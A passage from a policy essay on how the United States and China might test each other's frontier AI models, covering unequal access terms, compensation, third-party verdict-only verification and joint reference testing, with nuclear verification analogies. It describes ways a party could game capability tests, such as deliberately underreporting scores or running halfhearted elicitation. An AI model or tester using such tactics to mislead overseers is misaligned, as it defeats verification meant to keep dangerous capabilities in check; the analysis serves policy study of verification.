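A deal in which each side opens one model looks unequal to Beijing, because China has already opened dozens. An American negotiator would answer that Chinese companies did this for their own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander think the aim was to embed Chinese models widely in technology at home and abroad. The United States already has access to these models without a deal, so the imbalance gives China little leverage unless it can credibly threaten to stop opening them.

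Beijing has spent much of 2026 making that threat more credible. In July, officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing is making clear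 it can shut off the flow, though it isn't doing so now.

MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. But a month later Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that open releases had continued and that Xi had endorsed both openness and control in the same speech. Webster thought Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance the two.

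DeepSeek's risk policy of December 3 suggests a compromise. The company says it remains committed to open weights, partly because they let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. But it will now separately approve a model for its online service and for download. Before publishing weights, it will compare the model with the strongest one already available for download and with the leading closed models. Presumably the models furthest ahead of those already public will face the most scrutiny.

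Those models matter most for checking a limit, and they are where the trailing state's argument about its own openness is weakest. A published model shows only the minimum that its country can do. If an American tester gets a DeepSeek model to break into a well-defended practice network, China has that ability, but if the tester fails, China may still have it in an unpublished model. Testing open weights can therefore expose a breach of the limit but can't rule one out in other models.

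### What China could still offer

China's secret models are also what it has left to trade. The offers below are hypothetical, and neither Dong nor Xiao proposes any of them.

Unreleased commercial models would be the easiest thing to offer. American estimates of China's lag would improve considerably if testers could see the models DeepSeek or Alibaba had not released. But a one-for-one exchange would still be unequal, so China would probably have to offer something more.

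Military and state-run models would be worth much more to Washington, but it is hard to imagine Beijing offering them. The October draft would ban exports of the core technology in models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also cover AI agents that serve national defense, core government work and key information infrastructure. Beijing could make exceptions, but the list is a fair guide to what it most wants to protect. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Sun Chenghao expects little mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities in the near term. The Pentagon is also unlikely to open its own military models in return.

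Beijing could also promise to keep letting Chinese companies release strong open-weight models. The government is claiming more power to stop releases, so a promise not to use that power would have some value. China would give up fairly little, since openness already helps its companies, and American testers would keep the best access they have. But Washington would be rewarding its rival for making powerful models available to everyone, including the terrorists both governments say they want to keep from getting them.

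### Why a weaker state might refuse inspection

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and for decades kept a small arsenal without disclosing its size or location. When other governments asked for more openness, Chinese officials and arms control scholars answered that nuclear transparency favors the stronger side. Suppose an attacker can find 90% of a country's missiles and destroy 90% of those it finds, so that 19% survive. A country with 2,000 missiles would have 380 left, enough to deter an attack, so it could safely publish its total. A country with 20 missiles would have about four left, and an attacker who knew that might take the risk.

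Now suppose the second country keeps its number of missiles secret. The attacker has found 18 missiles, but can't tell whether the country has 20 or 60. If it has 60, about 44 will survive the attack. This doubt protects the weaker country, and an inspector who counted the missiles would remove that protection.

Chinese officials have concluded that openness about intentions, such as China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, matters more than openness about numbers, and that the countries with the biggest arsenals should go first. In 2020 the United States pressed China to join its arms control talks with Russia. The Chinese official Fu Cong replied that China would join the next day if the United States came down to China's level. By the usual estimates, the American stockpile was then more than ten times as large. (British governments between the world wars also worried about letting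 inspectors see how weak they were.)

AI makes this old worry worse. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the CISS collection, writes that better AI for reconnaissance and targeting could help the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. If that is right, China has a pressing reason to learn what American military AI can do, but it also has more to hide. Qi thinks neither country is willing to look weak in military AI.

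A test of Chinese models could reveal several kinds of weakness, including how far behind they are. Testing China's best unreleased model would help Washington judge whether the US lead had grown as long as McGuire wants. If China uses that model to defend its networks, the testers would also learn which attacks that model misses.

A test could also produce evidence of copying. Testers might find that a Chinese model sometimes calls itself Claude, or makes the same odd mistakes as an American model. This wouldn't prove much, because a model can pick up such traits from the many chatbot-written texts on the internet. But with sanctions under discussion, Beijing couldn't safely assume that American officials would wait for proof before imposing them.

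The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because hiding a missile can save it from destruction, whereas hiding a model's test scores does not protect the model. China's published models also show roughly how capable its companies are, and much of the weakness is therefore already visible.

It also isn't clear whether Beijing would want Washington to overestimate or underestimate its AI capability. A small nuclear power wants its rival to suspect that it is stronger than it looks. In AI, however, looking strong risks punishment, since the success of Kimi K3 led to talk of sanctions. China's diplomats may want Washington to think the country is further behind than it is, while its generals want the opposite and its companies advertise every gain to their customers. An inspection would make it hard to satisfy all three.

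### What secrecy costs the weaker side

A state that can't see its rival's capabilities may greatly overestimate them. After launching the first satellite in 1957, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles and let nobody check. American intelligence predicted that it would have hundreds of them within a few years. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the United States was well into a buildup that would give it 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet secrecy had hidden a real weakness but had also helped justify a much larger American arsenal.

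The secrecy around Mythos seems to be having a similar effect on China. AsiaOne reports that the model's abilities have worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. If Washington suspected that one of them had secretly succeeded, it would probably respond the same way. Secrecy also makes limits harder to negotiate. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told a Brookings event in October that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, partly because the necessary data didn't exist.

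Whether a trailing state should accept inspection anyway depends largely on how its rival would respond to the results. If the United States is racing mainly because it fears a hidden Chinese breakthrough, a test showing that China is well behind could ease that fear, and China would gain from letting the testers in. If Washington is mainly trying to widen its lead, it would take the same result as evidence that its export controls were working and should continue. McGuire and Anthropic both want a wider lead, and the Commerce Department was still tightening chip controls in November. On that evidence, Beijing has good reason to expect that Washington would respond by keeping the controls.

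## Unequal access terms and compensation

Identical terms suit testers who have about the same to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals with similar models, and they tested each other's public models in 2025. Earlier this year they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models again, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. The United States and China aren't so evenly matched, and many of the objections to mutual access are really objections to equal access. The two governments could agree on different terms for each side. Or they could keep the terms equal and have the side that gains more pay the other. (Apart from those credited to a named source, the arrangements below are illustrations.)

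### Ways to limit a test

One unequal arrangement gives the leading state weight access and the trailing state only query access. American testers would take home the weights of an unreleased Chinese model, while Chinese testers would send prompts to an American model that stayed on its owner's servers. The leading state would hand over neither its weights nor its methods, so it would avoid both losses it faces under equal terms. American engineers would find little worth copying in the Chinese model, but they could study it for weaknesses in any Chinese systems that run on it.

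The assurance goes to the side that needs it less, and the trailing state's weaker testers can't retrain the model to stop it from refusing. As a partial fix, the owner could retrain the model on examples the visitors supply, without sharing the weights. Some AI companies already sell this service to ordinary customers. The visitors would get much of the benefit of weight access, provided the owner really did the training.

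The leading state could also insist on showing only older models, since most technical secrets lose their value over time. If China is eight months behind, as McGuire estimates, and its testers see American models only once they are six months old, the test shows China something it would have built about two months later anyway. But a model that breaks the limit could be in use for those six months before anyone outside the country examined it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so findings about a six-month-old model would probably be out of date before testing began.

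A late test can still deter cheating if the cheat expects to be caught, which requires that the owner be unable to swap in a tamer model when the six months are up. The owner could publish a code like the one in Dong's proposal on the day training ends, and later produce the matching model. This would not expose a model the owner never registered. The two sides would also have to agree on the size of the lead. If China were only three months behind, its testers would be examining a model weaker than China's best.

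A cap on the number of queries makes distillation harder, because distillation requires many outputs, but a low cap also makes rare successes easy to miss. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on one attempt in a hundred, which is often enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With a cap of 30 attempts, they would have a 26% chance. The same cap hurts the trailing state's testers more, because they are less skilled and waste more attempts on bad prompts. They could reasonably ask for a higher cap, but they are the people it is meant to restrain. A cap also counts all outputs equally, even though one working attack on a common program could be worth more to a rival than 100,000 ordinary answers.

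Another option is to let the visitors choose the tasks and have the owner's engineers run them, so that the visitors never touch the model. The engineers know the model better than anyone, so in principle they could get the highest score. But they work for the party that wants a low score, and outsiders would struggle to tell a halfhearted attempt from an honest failure. Brundage and colleagues, writing about independent audits of AI companies, object to firms "checking their own homework" and want auditors to set their own criteria. The results would be more believable if the visitors stood over the engineers and suggested what to try next, but the visitors would then also see up close how some of the world's best testers work.

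The number of tests can differ too. Suppose the United States has 12 models strong enough to matter and China has four. If each side were allowed four tests, China's models would all be tested but only a third of the American ones would be, so a single American model over the limit would have a two-in-three chance of going untested. If each side could test half of the other's models, China would test six and the United States two, and a single model over the limit on either side would have a 50% chance of being tested. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe similarly allowed more inspections of countries that had more military sites.

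Giving both states equal odds of detection would expose them unequally, because the leading state would open six models and the trailing state two. Both would also have an incentive to manipulate the count. A developer could merge several specialized models into one, or hold back the version with the best tools and call it a product rather than a model. China publishes dozens of models, so it might be the side with more of them unless the agreement counted only the strongest. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier" models as those no more than a year behind the best, and by McGuire's estimate the top Chinese models would qualify.

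### A third party that reports only a verdict

All of these arrangements let one rival see at least some of the other's results. A third party could instead do the testing and announce only whether the model is within the limit, so that neither rival would see any outputs.

Testing by a third party protects secrets very well if the tester is honest, skilled and hard to steal from, but it isn't obvious who that would be. Britain's testers have the skill, but Beijing would see them as American allies. A neutral country would have to build a team nearly as good as the leading state's, or its failure to find problems would be weak evidence that there were none. Its testing site would also become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Governments also have reason to distrust inspectors from international bodies, because American intelligence used the United Nations inspections in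 Iraq for its own purposes.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a way to do much of this with machines. The owner runs the model in its own data center, where special hardware sends out a stream of short codes. The codes commit the owner to one record of what the computers did, without revealing that record. Later the owner encrypts the full records and sends them to a second data center, which is on neutral territory and has equipment that both states have inspected. Software there confirms that the records match the codes and then runs the other state's checks on them. Both states learn the result, but the owner never sees the checks and the other state never sees the records. The data center then deletes the records.

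No existing system does all this, but Harack and colleagues think something close to it is possible with current hardware, and that states could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They acknowledge that their scheme can't by itself cover a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, and that it assumes software alone can do the checking. Both limits matter a lot for capability tests. A hacking test could get around the first by running on a sealed practice network, but relying on software is a bigger problem. Good testers look at how a model failed and try something else, so a fixed program written beforehand would probably get lower scores out of the model than they would. A clean result would then be weak evidence, as it is when the tester is unskilled.

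Even yes-or-no verdicts can reveal a model's score if a state may request enough of them. Seven verdicts, each about a different threshold, can narrow the score to within one percentage point. To prevent this, the two states would have to fix the threshold in advance and limit how many times either could ask.

None of this is likely to provide certainty. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, even though they assume auditors have deep access to a company's records and staff, which is far more than either government is likely to give the other.

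### The offer in *Before parity*

*Before parity*, the April essay in the China Books Review, proposes combining two of these limits. Washington and Beijing would negotiate a list of Chinese firms whose failure could endanger the whole system. Those firms could have Mythos search their code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's engineers would run the searches, under a cap on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to measure use. In return, China would offer "restraint." Institutions in allied countries would face fewer restrictions.

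The essay doesn't define restraint. The offer follows a prediction that Washington will tighten chip controls to slow China down, and that Beijing will consider this a breach of the understanding the two presidents reached at Busan in October 2025. Restraint may therefore mean not retaliating. It could also mean less hacking, since the essay argues elsewhere that deeper engagement should depend on "measurable shifts" in how China behaves in cyberspace. A reduction in hacking would be hard to measure, because states rarely admit to break-ins and a year without reported ones may only mean that nobody noticed them.

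The proposal is for cyber defense, and nobody would be checking whether Mythos complied with a limit. Chinese officials would still learn how many flaws the model can find in software they depend on, which they badly want to know. But they couldn't fully trust the number. If Mythos found 50 flaws, an American engineer could report 40 and leave the other ten available to American spies, and the bank or power company would have no way to tell.

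The firms would also have to show their code to a company from a rival country. According to the essay, big Chinese platforms, which are designed to meet the government's surveillance demands, give attackers an unusually large target. Beijing would probably be least willing to submit the systems that most needed help. The cap is a further problem for large firms. At ten tokens a line, a bank with 100 million lines of code would use up a billion tokens for the model to read the code once, before testing any suspected flaws.

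Even so, there is a decent argument for offering China supervised access to Mythos. The essay assumes that Chinese intelligence is already doing everything it can to get at the model, and it suggests that the further behind China believes it is, the more tempted it will be by sabotage. If that's right, supervised access would make the United States somewhat safer. The June export order has made the offer much harder politically, though.

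### What an unequal exchange is worth

Invented numbers help show when a payment is necessary and who would owe it. Suppose that under equal and fairly open access, each state gets assurance worth 4 to it, but secrets worth 10 leak from the leading state and 2 from the trailing state. Suppose also that each state gains exactly what the other loses through leaks.

The leading state gets 4 in assurance, loses 10 and gains 2, for a net of −4. The trailing state gets 4, loses 2 and gains 10, for a net of +12. The leading state will refuse unless the trailing state pays it at least 4. The trailing state could pay up to 12 without ending up worse off than it would be with no deal.

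Suppose both sides accept tight limits on the tests, such as a third party that reports only a verdict. Each side is a little less sure of the result, so assurance is worth 3 instead of 4, but leaks fall to 1 in each direction. Both states end at +3, and neither owes the other compensation.

If the leading state gets access to weights and the trailing state gets only queries, the leading state might have to compensate its rival. Suppose assurance is worth 4 to the leading state and 1 to the trailing state, while the leading state leaks information worth 1 and the trailing state leaks information worth 2. If each state gains what the other leaks, the leading state ends at +5 and the trailing state at 0, so the trailing state has no reason to sign without compensation.

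| Terms | Leading state | Trailing state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, no payment | −4 | +12 | 8 |
| Open access, trailing state pays 4 | 0 | +8 | 8 |
| Open access, trailing state pays 8 | +4 | +4 | 8 |
| Tight access for both, no payment | +3 | +3 | 6 |
| Weights one way, queries the other, no payment | +5 | 0 | 5 |

The total always equals the assurance the tests create, because any secrets one state loses are an equal gain for the other. Open access therefore has the higher total, 8 compared with 6. But the states benefit from the extra 2 only if they can arrange a payment without losing that much to haggling, delay and mistakes.

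There are good reasons to doubt that compensation would work. Only the leading state knows what its secrets are worth, and it gains by exaggerating. If it claims that it would lose 16 from the leak rather than 10, it can demand a payment of 10 instead of 4, and the trailing state can't check the claim without seeing the secrets. One side's loss also doesn't always equal the other's gain. A training trick may be worth little to a country without enough chips to use it. A leaked hacking method that reached criminals could hurt both countries, in which case their combined gain would be less than the value of the assurance.

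### Whether the rival's gain matters

A payment of 4 leaves the leading state as well off as it would have been without the deal, and leaves its rival 8 better off. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how much a state should mind a rival gaining more than it does. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that optimists about international institutions had misunderstood the realist account of why states fail to cooperate. Realists think a state will often reject a deal that benefits it for fear that its partner will benefit more.

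A simple way to put this fear into the example is to subtract something for the gap:

value of a deal = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

Here k measures how much a state cares about the gap. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If k is 1, it minds being one unit behind its rival as much as losing one unit.

With k at 1, a payment of 4 is far too low. The leading state gains nothing and falls 8 behind, so it values the deal at −8. It needs a payment of at least 6⅔. The trailing state, if it weighs the gap the same way, will pay no more than 9⅓. A deal is still possible, but the range of acceptable payments is now less than 3 wide, down from 8. As k rises, the range keeps shrinking toward a payment of exactly 8, which gives both states +4 and leaves no gap between them. A deal becomes impossible only if the states care about nothing except the gap, since they can't both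 come out ahead of each other.

Tight access does much better by this measure. Both states gain 3, so the gap is zero and the deal is worth 3 to each of them whatever the value of k. Giving one state weights and the other queries does worse than it first appeared. The trailing state gains nothing while its rival gains 5, so with k at 1 the trailing state would count the deal as a loss of 5.

The likely size of k for the United States and China is disputed. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains hinder cooperation when only two states are involved, but matter much less when there are more. AI is closer to the two-state case, because two powers are far ahead of anyone else. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states were not already in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever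 the other does. By that measure, a deal about bioweapons advice should survive some concern about relative gains, while a limit on government hacking might not.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traces states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, rather than to a fixed preference for being ahead. This seems the most useful way to think about testing, where k depends on what leaks. The leading state has much less reason to care if the leaked secret helps Chinese companies write better customer-service software than if it helps the Chinese military break into American networks.

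The realists did not concede, and Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) repeated the debate in a three-way exchange. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons why states watch each other's gains. Snidal responded with another proof. None of them was writing about AI, and a model can't show how American and Chinese officials feel about each other's gains. But anyone who suspects that Grieco is right about these two governments should prefer tight access to open access with a payment, because tight access doesn't depend on whether he is right.

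### What the states could pay with

Under open access, the trailing state owes compensation, which could be unrelated to AI. For example, China could lower tariffs or promise reliable supplies of rare earth metals. Either would do little to change which country has the better models. But the deal would be politically difficult, because American officials would have to explain why they had let Chinese testers see the country's best AI in exchange for a trade concession.

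Suitable compensation is harder to find when the leading state owes it, because what its rival most wants would help that rival catch up. Harack and colleagues conclude that agreements to transfer knowledge or resources, including chips, depend mainly on whether the receiving state can show that it won't use what it receives against the sender. They think such agreements are about as verifiable as similar deals over civilian nuclear energy were, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. In 2026, the United States has shown that it can tolerate little of that risk.

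Help with cyber defense is probably the best of the likely forms of compensation, because it may be worth a lot to the recipient while the leading state gives up little. In the last row of the table, help that lowered the United States' payoff by 1 and raised China's by 4 would leave both at +4. A less obvious drawback is that American spies can no longer use any flaw that a Chinese bank repairs. This objection is weaker for software that both countries run. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources for a common goal as already verifiable, and a joint fund to repair widely used open-source programs would fit that description.

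Safety methods are easier to share but provide little bargaining leverage. If the United States has a better way to stop models from helping terrorists, it wants China to use it whether or not China agrees to testing. Threatening to withhold it would be foolish, and Beijing would know that. Some safety methods, such as training models to follow instructions more reliably, also make models more useful, including to militaries.

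Giving the trailing state testing tools would directly address its main weakness. If American tools raised the value of China's assurance from 1 to 3, China would need much less other compensation. But the best tools would also help China get more out of its own models. Britain's AI Security Institute already gives away general-purpose testing software, so the United States would have to offer either tools China can get for free or tools it would rather not share.

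Chips are the payment Beijing would value most, and they would also narrow the American lead most directly. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analyzes what happens when states bargain over something that also makes them stronger. In the model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and each division sets the odds if they go to war in the next round. The states settle into a stable division if extra territory barely changes the odds, but if it changes them a lot, the state that starts out weaker loses nearly everything through a series of small concessions. War becomes possible when a single concession would change the odds suddenly, as control of the far side of a river might, because the state that gains it can't credibly promise not to ask for more.

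Chips are something like ordinary territory in this model. A government can ship them in batches, or rent them out from data centers it controls, and stop if the other side breaks its word. Know-how is more like the river crossing, because nobody can take it back once it is shared. An engineer can explain in an afternoon a technique that took a year to discover.

Fearon also found that the more states care about the future, the less they concede in each round. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power care a great deal about the future, so they would presumably want to offer compensation in very small instalments, perhaps too small to persuade the other side to open a secret model.

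The leading state could instead offer a promise of restraint as compensation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The paper aims to prevent a war started out of fear, and doesn't suggest trading the promise for tests. But the promise is very attractive as compensation because it gives away no chips, methods or models. Patell and Guest deny that restraint is a favor to anyone, because avoiding such a war benefits the United States too.

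They give two reasons why a promise like that is hard to believe. The United States would make it now but have to keep it later, when it might be so much stronger that it could break its word with little consequence. And the officials who made the promise might have left office or changed their minds by then. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible if the rival is unsure how powerful AI will get or what the United States intends, because modest reassurance might then be enough. Even so, chips would be more secure compensation than a promise, because China could keep the ones it had already received if the deal fell apart.

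### The case against trading at all

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, oppose any such compensation. They say the United States shouldn't even contemplate a "transactional quid pro quo", such as letting China buy more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models. They expect Beijing to see pressure on those models as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies, with safety as a pretext. Such pressure would also fit poorly with American policy, which has encouraged open models at home since 2025.

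Their other reason is about American politics. If export controls stay out of the talks, people who want the controls tightened can still support cooperation on safety, as McGuire does. Once chips are traded for testing, every argument about chips is also an argument about testing. If the two governments had agreed to such a trade before the Commerce Department's November rule on data centers in third countries, Beijing might have called the rule a breach and sent the American testers home.

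This is a good argument for keeping chips out of a testing deal, but a weaker one against including cyber-defense help or a joint repair fund, which don't require Washington to loosen any restrictions. MacCarthy and Schonander also have an easier task than someone designing mutual tests, because the parallel exchange they propose exposes few secrets and so requires no compensation. If the two governments did agree to test each other's models, the same dislike of trades would push them toward tightly limited access, which would keep each side's leaks small enough that neither needs compensation.

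## Joint reference testing on models neither side needs to protect

Tight access protects secrets, but it doesn't help testers who can't tell how much they are missing. In joint reference testing, both states would test the same open-weight model, so these testers could compare their results with a better tester's. Because anyone can download the model, neither state would expose one it wants to protect.

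The two governments agree on a model, a set of tasks, and some conditions, such as the number of attempts. Each tests the model on its own computers with whatever prompts and tools it chooses. They then exchange scores but not methods. The difference between the scores is the elicitation gap for that model on those tasks. When the weaker tester later examines one of its rival's secret models under agreed access terms, it adds the gap to its own score as a safety margin.

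The scheme as a whole is an illustration, but parts of it have precedents. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, has promoted cooperation between the two countries on red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

### How the safety margin works

Suppose the leading state's testers get the reference model to pass 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the trailing state's testers get it to pass 42%. The trailing state then treats its own later scores as up to 18 points too low. If the agreed limit is 50%, its officials ask for a closer look at any model that scores 32% or higher in their own tests. That would include the model they wrongly cleared at 40% in the first invented example, which they would now treat as possibly scoring 58%.

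The leading state benefits too. If both governments have already seen its testers score a public model 18 points higher than the trailing state's engineers did, then a 60% score on a model those engineers put at 42% looks less like a hostile accusation. The trailing state might then believe the result without the leading state having to hand over its test runs.

The 18-point gap is only an estimate. With 100 tasks, chance alone could put the true gap anywhere from about 4 to 32 points. With 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to about 14 to 22, and a cautious tester would use 22 as the margin. The leading state's 60% is also only a lower bound on what the model can do. If perfect elicitation would get 70%, adding the margin brings the trailing state's score level with its rival's, but both are still 10 points too low.

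One result can't show whether the weaker tester misses a fixed number of points or a fixed share of them. A score of 42% is both 18 points below 60% and 70% of 60%. With a limit of 50%, the difference hardly matters, since the alarm goes off at 32% under the first rule and 35% under the second. With a limit of 20%, it goes off at 2% or 14%. Tests on several models of different strengths would show which rule fits better.

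The trailing state should test the reference model under the same conditions it will face when testing secret models. If its testers will only be able to send those models a limited number of queries, they should test the reference model with the same limit. With access to its weights, they would probably do better, and the margin would be too small. Chinese testers may also do better on DeepSeek's models because they know them unusually well, so the states could use one model from each country.

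### What friendly governments have found

Allied governments have already compared their testing in this way. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies since renamed, ran a pilot in October and November 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test in which some questions have no answer.

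| Institute | Math, first result | Math, after checking code | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |

The American institute scored 9.4 points higher than the British one on the reading test. The three institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the differences would matter. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The gap therefore reflects effort more than skill, and nobody could distinguish the two from the scores alone.

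The math results are more worrying for a scheme that keeps methods secret. Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and logs, and found that the difference came from how they extracted the model's final answer and how much they let the model write. Rivals who exchanged only scores couldn't have found the cause. They would have included the 6.5 points in the safety margin, making the margin wrong for any later test without the same fault.

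The network's next exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third exercise, which tested agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). In one of its two parts, Singapore tested two models in nine languages to see whether they would help with fraud or leak sensitive information, and France and South Korea ran variations. UK AISI reports that the larger model behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the smaller one in about 35%.

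The other part is more relevant here because it measured ability. Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). The teams began with the same settings, such as ten attempts per task, and then each changed different ones. This was a good way to learn which settings matter, but it can't show how much the teams' results would have differed if each had used its own methods.

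Results varied by chance even with the same settings. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and the other model did so on 49%. Two equally skilled testers who allowed one attempt per task could easily disagree about which tasks a model can do, though their total scores would differ less.

The exercises contain few real comparisons between testers, partly because most members don't run the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that the lead institutes ran them in every exercise, while other members often contributed in other ways. Kenya, for instance, wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and helped analyze the hacking results but didn't run any models.

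China isn't a member of the network, and no Chinese institute is listed among the participants in these exercises, even though the third tested models in Mandarin. The United States helped lead the pilot but isn't listed in either of the later two, so these exercises provide little evidence of how the two rivals' testers compare. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a smaller follow-up, with no other institutes, on agents that leak data during ordinary use.

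### How the margin could mislead

A reference model has to be public, but the models that worry governments most are secret and usually stronger. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese open-weight models, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark. A gap measured on GLM-5.2 might not hold for Mythos Preview.

Suppose the gap is 18 points on the reference model but 30 on the secret one. A secret model with a true score of 60% then scores 30% when the trailing state tests it. The trailing state adds 18, gets 48%, and clears a model that is over the limit. The gap could grow with stronger models because they can work on longer tasks with more tools, which gives a less skilled tester more ways to lower their scores by mistake. It could also shrink if stronger models need less help.

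There is already some evidence that the same change in testing affects models differently. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found that making the models' answers more random lowered one model's success rate but made no clear difference to the other's.

The difficulty of the tasks also affects the gap. On the pilot's math problems, all three institutes got scores within two points of each other because the model could solve nearly everything. On Cybench, both models failed most tasks, so a good tester would have had little chance to do better than the others. States would need tasks of medium difficulty and would have to replace them as models improved. Repeating the comparison on every strong new open-weight model would at least show whether the gap was growing.

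A state could also hide its skill by scoring low on purpose. If the leading state reports 45% instead of 60%, the gap appears to be 3 points, and the trailing state raises its alarm threshold from 32% to 47%. A secret model with a true score of 60% then scores 42% in the trailing state's tests and passes. This deception is easy for the leading state, and it is hard to prove that a team could have done better.

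An open model is a partial defense because outsiders can test it too. If a British institute gets 58% on the same tasks, a report of 45% from the world's best testers looks suspicious, and the trailing state can base its margin on the British score. But this works only for tasks that outsiders can see. Governments probably keep some of their best hacking methods secret, so public scores may understate what their testers can do.

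The trailing state has the opposite temptation, and might report 58% instead of 42% so that its rival thinks cheating is too risky. This wouldn't affect its own margin, since it would privately know the real figure. The leading state could ask for proof, but a list of solutions shows only that somebody solved the tasks, and the full test runs would expose the trailing state's methods.

Even honest scores reveal useful information to both states. The leading state learns that a model with a true score of 60% may score only 42% when its rival tests it. This would help a government considering cheating, though the safety margin removes much of that advantage. The trailing state learns that a model it already has can do much more than its own engineers have gotten it to do, so better methods are worth looking for.

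A go-between could hide the exact gap by announcing only that it is between 10 and 20 points. The trailing state, knowing that it scored 42%, would then estimate that its rival scored between 52% and 62%, and would have to use a margin of 20 points to be safe. Either way, the leading state reveals far less than it would by showing how its testers work.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union compared their ways of measuring nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had signed in 1974, barred underground tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither had ratified the treaty. Both said they were complying with it, but they disagreed about how to check. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives a detailed account that is very critical of the American side.

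The older method was seismology. Distant instruments record the waves from an explosion, and analysts use a formula to convert the size of the waves into a yield in kilotons. American analysts had derived their formula from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same yield. When analysts applied the same formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

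In 1977 a US Air Force review panel accepted that the formula needed a correction for the rock, but chose one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it didn't want to underestimate Soviet tests. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations. The US repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations during the 1980s. A trailing state that adds too large a margin to its AI scores could likewise make permitted models look like violations.

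President Reagan wanted to use CORRTEX instead. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the engineers work out the yield from how fast the cable gets shorter. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within about 30% under the right conditions, and described seismology as accurate only to within a factor of two. But if engineers misjudged the distance between the bomb and the cable by one meter, their CORRTEX estimate for a test near the limit would be off by about 50 kilotons.

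The two governments also disagreed about method because they wanted different treaties. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets visitors drill beside the bomb, so it can't detect secret tests. Moscow was offering to stop all nuclear testing, and checking a complete ban would require seismology. Reagan opposed a complete ban, and Van der Vink and Paine believe his administration played down seismology partly to delay one. They also cite Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX wouldn't be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology.

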